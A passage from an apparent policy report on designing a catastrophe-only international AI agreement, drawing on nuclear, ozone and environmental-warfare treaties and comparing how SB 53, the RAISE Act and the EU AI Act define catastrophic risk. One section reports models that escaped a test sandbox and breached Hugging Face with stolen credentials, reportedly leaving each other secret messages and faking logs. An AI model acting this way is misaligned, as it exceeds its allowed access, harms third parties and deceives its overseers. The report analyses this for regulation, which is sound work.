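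**Amendment by unanimity.** If R can veto the ethics clause, the agreement is certain to be worth +1 to it, so a veto is very reassuring to a member. But any one member can also keep an outdated rule in force, as the United States did when it blocked the extension of the test ban in 1991. In an AI agreement, a leading state could refuse to tighten a limit that its own companies had found a way around. Unanimity also does not stop members from interpreting existing terms more broadly, and it does nothing for outsiders.

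**Expiry dates.** FATF worked under fixed terms for 30 years, but these did not keep its mandate narrow because members added work when they renewed it. In 2004 they renewed the mandate for a record eight years, and the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004) gives the addition of terrorist financing as one reason for the longer term. *Financial Action Task Force Issues Revised Mandate for 2008-2012* (Zagaris, 2008) reports that the 2008 revision named proliferation financing as an emerging threat. An expiry date protects a government with doubts about an agreement only if renewal requires that government's consent. Expiry dates also give members a regular chance to update rules for new AI systems, but they let a company or state prepare to race ahead on the day the limits lapse. Some draft AI agreements set conditions for ending the agreement instead of a fixed date.

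An agreement could limit the growth of its mandate by having no standing secretariat, since without permanent staff nobody has a career interest in new tasks. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a tiny support unit, and its mandate has not expanded, but it has also been unable to check compliance. For AI, the loss of expertise would be serious. Members that meet once a year would be discussing models that had already been replaced, and small states would have to rely on experts from the United States, China or the companies. A secretariat with a fixed budget and no right to propose new subjects would preserve more expertise. FATF's history gives little reason to think that abolishing the staff would have stopped its strongest members from expanding the mandate.

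**Easy exit.** If R can leave freely once the ethics clause is added, the agreement is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = +0.4 to R, so R joins. But if members also punish outsiders, lowering their payoff by 3, R would stay and accept −1 because leaving would be worse. This is roughly the position of a small country that dislikes FATF's rules. Easy exit is dangerous in an agreement limiting frontier AI, since a state could leave just as its lead became decisive. A notice period would give the others some warning, though perhaps not enough time to catch up.

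An AI agreement could follow the Additional Protocol and put each new subject in a separate protocol that binds only the states that ratify it, as several later additions to the ozone treaty do. No government would take on a new duty without its consent, so none would have to block the others from adopting new rules. But coverage would be uneven, because the states that worry others most might decline to ratify. That would be a greater problem for rules on loss of control than for rules on ransomware.

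The right combination of safeguards depends on which country is worried about the mandate growing. The United States, which has warned against a drift towards global governance, would get most of what it needs from a closed list of harms and separate protocols for anything new. It is also powerful enough to ignore a bad rating. A small state without its own AI companies would gain little from these safeguards if members could still cut off its supply of chips. It would also need a promise that members will not penalise outsiders over subjects missing from the original list, and the strongest members would have to be willing to make that promise.

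## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol: winning members by linking issues

Promising to keep an agreement narrow removes one reason for governments to refuse it, but gives them no reason to join. Many scholars of international institutions expect a state to join when an agreement includes something it wants, so adding an issue can win a member that a narrower agreement would have lost.

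Two treaties are the usual examples of winning members by linking issues. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, later added a fund for poorer states.

### How linkage is supposed to work

Issue linkage means joining several subjects or benefits in one bargain, so that a state that loses on one gains on another. In 2001 the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, predicted that states would link more issues in three situations:

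- Many states with different priorities have to agree. If one government cares most about pollution and another about industrial growth, each can give way on the subject it cares less about.
- A rule benefits a few states and burdens others. A second subject can then compensate the losers.
- Members are strongly tempted to cheat. The United States might resist pressure at home for a tariff on European wine because it expects Europe to retaliate against American beef.

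Frontier AI seems to fit all three. Governments disagree about what they want from AI, a limit would burden the leading states most, and a secret violation could yield a large military advantage.

Linking issues also has drawbacks, so governments do not link every issue. Each added subject takes time to negotiate and gives some state a chance to hold up the whole agreement until it gets more. If one part fails, the linked parts may fail with it. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to keep adding subjects until the drawbacks of adding another would roughly equal the benefits. Their theory can therefore support an agreement that covers only a few subjects.

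For a catastrophe-only agreement, it is better to distinguish payments from rules, although a payment to a reluctant member is sometimes counted as an increase in scope. A clause on ethics would give members a new duty in a disputed area, whereas a fund or a supply of technology would benefit some members and require others to pay. An agreement can regulate a single subject and still offer benefits from several, as both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol do.

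### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had exploded a device before 1967. These five promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other members promise never to make or acquire one and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

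In return, the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge. It also commits them to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but sets no date. A further article promised cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals, but no state ever used this provision.

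The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with 43 members and now has 191, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined. The treaty has about as many members as the Biological Weapons Convention, but it also delegates inspections to an outside body, which regularly inspects members without nuclear weapons.

It is hard to say how much the offer of technology contributed. Many members could not realistically have built a bomb and mainly wanted their neighbours to be bound. Others relied on American or Soviet protection, and both superpowers pressed their allies to sign. Koremenos and colleagues cite the technology offer as clear evidence that negotiators adjust scope to make cooperation easier. The offer is good evidence of what the negotiators thought would help, but it doesn't show how many states would have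 stayed out without it.

### Grievances over the nuclear bargain

Both halves of the exchange caused lasting complaints. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century later. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, largely out of frustration with the lack of disarmament. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The dispute over technology started early. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. India was not a member of the treaty, but the test showed that civilian help could contribute to a weapon. The main exporting countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on stricter conditions for sales. They considered these controls necessary to prevent proliferation, but many importing countries thought the exporters were taking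 back part of what the treaty had promised.

In 2008 the suppliers made an exception that let India buy civilian nuclear technology without giving up its weapons or joining the treaty. This weakened the exchange, because a benefit attracts members only if outsiders cannot get it. Pakistan wanted a similar exception but did not receive one.

The treaty also shows how a linked issue can help at first and do harm later. In 1995, members had to decide whether to extend the treaty, and they made it permanent. To win over Arab governments, they adopted a resolution at the same conference in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2015, the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on that zone, and that year's review of the treaty ended without an agreed document, though the treaty remained in force.

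### The ozone fund and the trade ban

The first international treaty on the ozone layer, signed in Vienna in 1985, contained no targets. The Montreal Protocol added them two years later. It required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, by the end of the century. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could wait ten years longer.

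China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. Both expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators, and neither had done much to damage the ozone layer. If those refrigerators had used CFCs, they could have offset much of the industrial countries' cuts.

In June 1990 the members met in London and tightened the target to a complete phase-out. They also created a fund to pay the extra costs of poorer members, such as refitting a factory to use other chemicals. The United States had resisted the fund, partly because it feared a precedent for climate change, but dropped its opposition shortly before the meeting. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and its donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

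Poorer states also gained some control over the money. They hold half the seats on the fund's executive committee, and a vote passes only with a majority of both the rich and the poor members. The amended treaty acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on receiving the promised money and technology.

The protocol also limited trade with states that had not joined. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from these states, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members later stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A state outside the protocol could keep trading if it proved that it was following the rules.

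These limits addressed a problem that Koremenos and colleagues mention in connection with CFCs. Nobody can exclude a state from the benefits of an intact ozone layer, even if it does nothing to protect it. But members could block imports of that state's refrigerators, and as more states joined, it had fewer customers left outside the treaty.

The protocol had fewer than 70 members in the middle of 1990 and about 150 at the end of 1995. Every member of the United Nations has belonged since 2009. The fund may not explain all of this growth, because in the early 1990s the trade limits also took effect, the scientific evidence grew stronger, and chemical companies began to sell substitutes. The best evidence that the fund attracted members comes from China and India, which had both made financial help a condition of joining.

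### Evidence from 211 environmental treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol may be exceptions. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) looked for a general pattern across 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every state. By 2006, the number of states that had ratified each one ranged from 1 to 180.

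The researchers then recorded whether each text contained features such as numerical targets or a promise of financial help. They used a statistical model to estimate how each feature changed the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's subject, its other features and how long it had been open.

| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
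| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| A secretariat of its own | −34% | Yes |

An increase of 648% means about seven and a half times as many ratifications. The effects multiply in this model, so a treaty with both numerical targets and assistance for developing countries should attract about 0.70 × 7.48 = 5.2 times as many members as one with neither. In these estimates, assistance attracts more members than the targets drive away. Its effect was stronger among the poorest countries.

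The results on monitoring matter most for an AI agreement, because the earlier cases suggest that governments accept bans more readily than inspections. Bernauer and colleagues expected monitoring and enforcement to deter states from ratifying, but found no evidence that they did. Their estimates are imprecise, however, and the standard errors imply that the true effect of monitoring could plausibly be anywhere from 22% fewer ratifications to 43% more.

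The researchers also warn that much of the monitoring in these treaties may exist only on paper, and a government has no reason to fear inspections that it does not expect to happen. It would worry more about an inspector entering a military data centre.

The study's measurements are coarse. It records the same design features for the Montreal Protocol and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, although only Montreal restricted trade with non-members. It predicts 145 members for Montreal and 64 for Kyoto because Montreal had been open for ten years longer. It also gives every ratification the same weight, so the absence of the United States, which never ratified Kyoto, counts the same as the absence of a small island. A frontier AI treaty with 150 members could fail because two countries had not joined.

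The figure for assistance is probably too high as well. Negotiators are most likely to promise money when they need many poor countries to join, and such treaties would attract many members even without it. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and could not fully correct for it. They also think they probably underestimated how much specific targets discourage states from joining, since negotiators may have weakened the targets beforehand to attract members.

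The study doesn't test the central claim in favor of a catastrophe-only agreement, because it measures features related to depth and delegation, such as targets and monitoring, rather than the number of subjects a treaty covers. It also includes only treaties that governments concluded, so it leaves out any broad or intrusive treaty whose talks collapsed. The findings do weaken a common assumption behind the case for narrow scope, which is that every additional demand drives away members, since demands that came with help did not seem to do so.

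The researchers also found no significant effect on ratification from a treaty rule that members decide by unanimity, although such a rule ought to reassure governments that fear mission creep.

### When more members weaken an agreement

The evidence from trade is less encouraging. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) estimates how much the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995, increased trade between their members. Both had their largest effect when they had the fewest members. As more countries joined, the effect shrank until it was no longer statistically significant.

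They blame consensus decision-making. Each new member could block new rules, and under the older agreement a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it. Governments found other ways to protect their industries, and the members could not agree to forbid these methods.

This doesn't contradict the environmental study, which compared how many states joined different treaties, not how well the treaties worked afterwards. Bearce and colleagues accept that earlier comparisons found little conflict between depth and membership at the start. They point to a model by the political scientist Michael Gilligan, in which the conflict disappears if members can accept different levels of obligation. The Montreal Protocol allowed this by giving poorer states ten more years to comply. An AI agreement could likewise require more of states that train frontier models than of states that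 only use them.

An AI agreement that used benefits to attract a hundred governments and then gave each of them a veto might be unable to tighten its limits as models improved. It could instead offer governments benefits for joining without giving each an equal say in every rule.

### Paying R to accept inspectors

In the example of the three states, P and Q accept a catastrophe clause with an inspectorate, but R refuses it. Suppose P and Q also offer R access to technology. This access is worth 2 to R and leaves P and Q each worse off by 0.5, because they must pay for it and R might misuse the technology.

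| Agreement | P | Q | R | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe clause with an inspectorate | +2 | +1 | −1 | P, Q |
| The same, with technology access | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 | P, Q, R |
| The same, with access to the best chips | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2 | P, R |

All three states join once the agreement offers technology. The agreement now contains more than the version R refused, and it has more members. The inspectorate is unchanged, so R still gives up the same sovereignty, but it now gets enough in return to join.

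P and Q would make this offer only if R's membership were worth more than 0.5 to each of them. Otherwise they would do better without R, getting +2 and +1. R's membership is probably worth more than 0.5 to each if R has risky laboratories or data centres that criminals could rent.

The bottom row shows how the same method can break up the coalition. R has noticed that P and Q are willing to make concessions, so it now demands the most advanced chips, which are worth 3 to it. P still loses 0.5 from the concession, but Q loses 1.5 because it makes the chips and considers them vital to its army. Q's total falls to −0.5, so it leaves. If Q also has the leading AI companies, the remaining agreement between P and R does little to prevent a catastrophe.

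R would have joined for any offer worth more than 1, even without the best chips. But P and Q cannot see what R needs, and R has an incentive to exaggerate. Other states that would have joined without an offer may start to ask for one too.

P and Q could instead punish R for staying out, as members of the Montreal Protocol did by limiting trade. If they cut off trade worth 2 to R, it would lose 2 by staying out and only 1 by joining, so it would join. The offer of technology would also get R to join, but under the trade threat R would be worse off than if the agreement had never existed. It would then have good reason to resent the inspectors and look for a way to leave.

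A linked bargain can also fail after everyone has signed. If P and Q stop delivering the technology, R returns to −1 and leaves, even though nobody has broken the rule on catastrophe. The dispute over export licences in the Biological Weapons Convention is partly similar, but the promise to share was vague from the start, so members argue about what they owe one another.

Large packages can fail before they take effect. The WTO began a round of talks in 2001 under the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. According to Bearce and colleagues, this principle made it especially hard for members with widely different interests to conclude the talks, and after 14 years they effectively gave up. The previous round had succeeded, but only after the United States and the European Community used their economic power to force a conclusion.

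### What Pakistan and China ask for

At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, applied an old complaint about nuclear technology to AI. Roytburg quotes Pakistan's warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" and reads it as a criticism of American export controls on advanced chips, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

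Dar supported guardrails and said that people must stay in control of AI. He objected to a few states or companies setting the pace while restrictions held everyone else back, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He feared that a safety agenda could then become a strategy of exclusion. He also wanted forums with universal participation to deal with AI comprehensively, which is nearly the opposite of an agreement limited to catastrophic risks.

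Pakistan has made the same demand about technology in general. Arab News' *Pakistan calls for removal of technology restrictions to aid developing nations* reports that its deputy ambassador, Usman Jadoon, asked the Council for fair access to new technologies and an end to all "undue restrictions". Other countries have also raised the issue of access. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's 2026 debate, and equitable access was one of the main concerns, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

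China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in November that it must protect the right of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). This is close to the language of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fu also opposed using a technological lead to violate other states' sovereignty. This matters when assessing how much sovereignty a state would give up by joining an agreement, because a state that signs nothing may still lose control over its own affairs if its hospitals and ministries depend on AI that a foreign government can switch off.

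China has built an organisation around these concerns. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. No major Western democracy took part. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South.

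The organisation's stated aims, to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", cover far more than catastrophic risks. Its founding therefore gives some support to the view that states join for benefits, even when the subject is broad. The support is limited because only 29 countries joined, about 15% of the UN's membership. Some may have joined to please China rather than to gain technology, and such general aims require little of members.

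The organisation also affects how much a state gains by joining other agreements. If China supplies R with technology worth 1.5 and requires no inspections, the technology in P and Q's agreement adds only 0.5 to what R can get anyway. R's total for joining is then −0.5, so it stays out. A nuclear supplier that sells to a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduces that state's incentive to join in the same way. An offer of AI technology would work best if the United States and China both attached the same conditions to it.

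### What an AI agreement could offer

The American government already wants other countries to use its AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete packages, including chips, data centres, models and applications. But the government prefers to choose which governments and companies can buy them. A treaty that gave every member a right to computing power would limit whom the United States could refuse, so the state with the most to offer would give up some sovereignty. Selling outside a treaty also lets the United States set its own conditions and change them later.

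The ozone fund offered members a safer benefit than nuclear technology. It paid for equipment that replaced a harmful product, so every factory it converted reduced the danger, whereas a reactor can bring a state closer to a bomb. Advanced chips pose a similar risk to reactors, because a data centre built for medical research can also train a dangerous model.

For AI, the closest equivalent to the ozone fund would be help with screening DNA orders, detecting disease outbreaks and protecting computer networks. This help would make everyone safer and worry few exporters, but governments such as Pakistan's mainly ask for other things.

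Rented computing power might be a compromise. Members could use data centres abroad for their own hospitals, universities and companies, while the operator watched for very large training runs. The operator could also cut off a state that broke the agreement, which is easier than taking back chips after delivery. But the power to cut off access is a serious defect for a government that fears being denied technology. A treaty could reduce this fear by letting suppliers cut off a member only after an independent panel had found a violation. The environmental study found that treaties with a procedure for settling disputes attracted more members, which gives some reason to think this would help.

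Such an offer could persuade many states that use AI but do not build frontier models to join, and their membership would help mainly against misuse by non-state actors.

China is a harder case. It has its own AI companies and little need for rented American computers, but Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September. The United States could offer to relax the controls if China opened its large data centres to inspection. American officials might then learn much more about what Chinese companies were training. But China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed, and it could use them to train the systems the agreement was meant to prevent. The United States would have to judge whether inspections would reduce the danger more than better chips would increase it.

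## Writing a threshold of catastrophe: from the 1977 environmental warfare treaty to AI laws

The drafters of a catastrophe-only agreement have to define a catastrophe. Diplomats faced a similar task in the 1970s, when they wrote a treaty against using the environment as a weapon. Until 1972, the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to prolong the rains and turn enemy supply routes to mud. The Soviet Union proposed a ban at the UN General Assembly in 1974. Several delegations also cited the aims of the UN's 1972 environment conference in Stockholm, according to *A Sleeping Giant* (2024), a law journal article on the treaty.

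The Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977. It covers techniques that alter the Earth, its atmosphere or outer space by manipulating natural processes, such as steering a storm or setting off an earthquake. According to a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026), the convention bans the use of these techniques only if the use is hostile, damages or injures another member state, and has "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The effects need to meet only one of these three descriptions.

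The negotiators agreed on how to read each word:

| Word | Agreed reading |
|---|---|
| Widespread | Covers an area "on the scale of several hundred square kilometres" |
| Long-lasting | Lasts for months, "or approximately a season" |
| Severe | Seriously or significantly disrupts or harms human life, "natural and economic resources or other assets" |

UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* explains that these readings are in the negotiating record, which the General Assembly received in 1976, rather than in the treaty itself. The record also lists events that the negotiators expected to cross the threshold whenever a state caused them for hostile purposes, including earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in weather patterns. A government that set off an earthquake for such purposes could therefore not easily argue that the damaged area was too small for the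 treaty to apply.

### What a threshold permits

Mexico and Argentina were among the critics of the threshold during the negotiations. They feared that banning only effects above a certain size would make smaller attacks look legitimate. For example, an army that covered one airfield in fog for a morning would probably not violate the convention. The General Assembly approved the text by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. Later efforts to clarify or remove the threshold did not change the wording.

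The objection is partly overstated, since other laws of war still apply to an attack too small for this convention. But the threshold was less necessary than it looks, because the convention covers only hostile use. That already excludes farmers who seed clouds, so the threshold mainly exempts small hostile acts. The Biological Weapons Convention has no threshold of harm because whether a state may keep germs depends on its purpose.

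The convention also gives little support to the idea that a narrow scope attracts members. It covers one unusual kind of weapon and has no inspectorate, yet it has fewer than half as many members as the Biological Weapons Convention. Most governments neither had such weapons nor feared them, so they had little reason to join. Peace Magazine's *How Much is Too Much?*, a report on a symposium about the threshold, noted 15 years after the signing that nobody had rigorously applied the treaty.

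Three weeks after the environmental warfare treaty opened for signature, another diplomatic conference adopted a similar phrase in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which regulates international armed conflicts. The Protocol prohibits methods of warfare expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". The damage must meet all three conditions, whereas the earlier treaty requires only one, and many negotiators understood "long-term" to mean decades.

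Suppose an army makes it rain until 600 square kilometres of farmland flood for three weeks and the harvest is lost. This violates the Environmental Modification Convention, which covers effects that are widespread, long-lasting "or" severe. It does not violate the environmental rule in Protocol I, which requires damage to be widespread, long-term "and" severe, because three weeks is not long-term. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court kept the "and" and added that the damage must be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. In an AI treaty with a similar list of effects, the choice between "and" and "or" could matter just as much.

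### How AI laws and drafts define catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban superintelligence.

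The California wording below comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York wording comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The definition of superintelligence comes from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the institute's researchers.

| Text and term | Operative words and numbers | Type |
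|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | A "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control | Harm, combined with an activity |
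| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or deception of the developer that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Harm, except for deception, which is an activity |
| SB 53, "frontier model" | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Proxy |
| RAISE Act, the same three terms | The same wording and numbers, but "loss of value of equity" does not count as damage | As in SB 53 |
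| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | A risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", with a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes such capabilities above 10^25 FLOP | Capability, with a proxy |
| EU code of practice, named systemic risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Capability and possible harm |
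| Draft treaty, "artificial superintelligence" | AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" | Capability, with a proxy |

The threshold of 50 casualties is not based on a scientific finding. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and a later version lowered the figure. New York's original law also used 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state then replaced its definition with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A shared number helps companies that operate in both states, even if it is arbitrary.

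Both state laws also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The exclusion makes sense for a state, which cannot regulate the federal government, but a treaty that copied it would exempt governments' own AI projects. A treaty modelled on Resolution 1540 would also exempt them.

The European definition covers much more than catastrophes. It includes significant effects on fundamental rights or "society as a whole", so large-scale discrimination could qualify. The code of practice focuses on four risks, but one of them is harmful manipulation, which could lead a regulator to judge what AI systems tell people.

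### What each type of definition can do before harm occurs

A definition based on harm matches what governments fear and works for any technology. But nobody can count casualties in advance, so SB 53 requires developers to plan for a "foreseeable and material risk" without specifying how likely the harm must be. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will cause a billion-dollar disaster. The expected loss is $1 million a year, which a large company could consider immaterial even though a government could find the risk alarming. SB 53 also lets each large developer define the capability thresholds it uses to assess such risks.

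Regulators can apply a capability definition before anyone is hurt, by testing what a model can do. But the tests may miss an ability, or the model may behave differently when it detects a test. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as AI improves. A dangerous model could fall below that standard a few years later while still being just as dangerous, although the presumption based on compute might still cover it.

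A more basic problem with the draft treaty's definition is that no one could safely test whether a system can destroy humanity. The draft therefore assumes that anyone who trains AI above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Like the 1976 list of earthquakes and storms, this assumption lets inspectors rely on a fact they can establish in place of one they cannot.

Activities such as an AI agent leaving its test environment can serve as a warning after a dangerous model is trained but before a disaster. They leave traces in computer logs, and a rule can apply to them even when nobody is injured. But the developer has to notice them, and applying words such as "deceptive" requires judging what the model was doing and why.

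Training compute is the easiest criterion to establish early, since a developer plans it before training begins. However, the compute thresholds vary greatly between the texts. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities in the EU and would be at fifty times the draft treaty's main training limit, but it would not count as a frontier model in California.

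Compute is only a rough guide to danger. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years and fall well below California's threshold. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for later training, but not the compute used to operate the finished model, even though more compute at that stage can also make a model more capable.

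### The agents that hacked Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. According to its account of the incident (OpenAI, 2026), the company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and the models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that could reach only a service for fetching software packages.

The models used a lot of computing power to look for a way out. They found an unknown flaw in the package service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to break in and take solutions from its production database.

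KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attackers carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company has since deactivated.

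The breach meets part of California's definition of catastrophic risk because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The models arguably also evaded their developer's control. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, disputed that they had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. But the law requires only that a model evade control, which it can do while pursuing the task it was given.

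The harm was far too small, however. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was nowhere near $1 billion. That rules out every kind of reportable incident except deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the three elements of that category:

- **Deception.** In July they found this element uncertain, because public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A later investigation by the research group METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That makes deception much easier to argue.
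- **Outside a test designed to elicit it.** KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape and an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the words of the law better.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest element to satisfy, because the actual harm was so far from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

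On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR's findings came out later that month. The office then told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Another part of SB 53 may still have applied. It requires large developers to give the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But it covers only the developers' own assessments, so the state depends on developers to recognise that an incident matters.

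Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. It would have required reports when a model acted autonomously without a user's request, but only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Wiener may be right, though OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk under SB 1047 too.

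The European rules come closer to covering the breach. The code of practice names both cyber offence and loss of control, and it gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. No minimum number of casualties applies. The AI Act, however, exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and at least one of the models was an unreleased prototype. Even so, on 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed such escapes.

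The models would not count as superintelligence under the draft treaty, since stealing test answers falls far short of destroying humanity. But their training almost certainly exceeded the treaty's limits, so if it had been in force early enough, it would have stopped OpenAI from building them. The same limits would also have stopped models that never attacked anyone.

OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The proposed test is conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This definition is based on activity and would clearly include the Hugging Face breach.

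### A wave of smaller attacks

The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 was a larger problem but is harder to fit into these definitions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks used existing methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the October breaches are thought to have involved AI.

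SB 53 does not cover most of this activity because it requires the harm to arise from a single incident. If each of the 830 Japanese breaches had cost $1.5 million, the total would have been about $1.2 billion, but no breach would have come close to the threshold on its own. One large attack on shared software could do the same damage and qualify.

Even then, it might not qualify, because the law covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and people directed many of these attacks. A criminal gang that closely supervised an AI system while it shut down a country's hospitals could cause more than 50 deaths and still fall outside the definition, unless the model had also evaded control. But for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, expert-level help to a human is enough. An international agreement that used California's wording would therefore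 miss a major form of non-state misuse.

The EU's code of practice does better because its description of cyber offence includes lowering the barriers for human attackers. Developers must assess that risk in advance, whether or not a later attack is large. But they can't do much about a model that criminals have already downloaded, and a developer outside Europe may never have signed the code.

The draft treaty would not treat these attacks as a step towards superintelligence. Its limits could prevent the training of stronger models that future attackers might use, but would not remove the models attackers already have on their computers.

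If the 1977 formula were applied to AI, its coverage would depend on whether "or" or "and" joined its criteria. The wave of attacks was widespread and lasted for months, but most of the individual attacks were not severe by any ordinary standard. The treaty would cover the wave if it used "or", but if it used "and", governments would first have to agree to consider the attacks' combined effects.

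### The cryptographic weaknesses of 5 December

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first and saw no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

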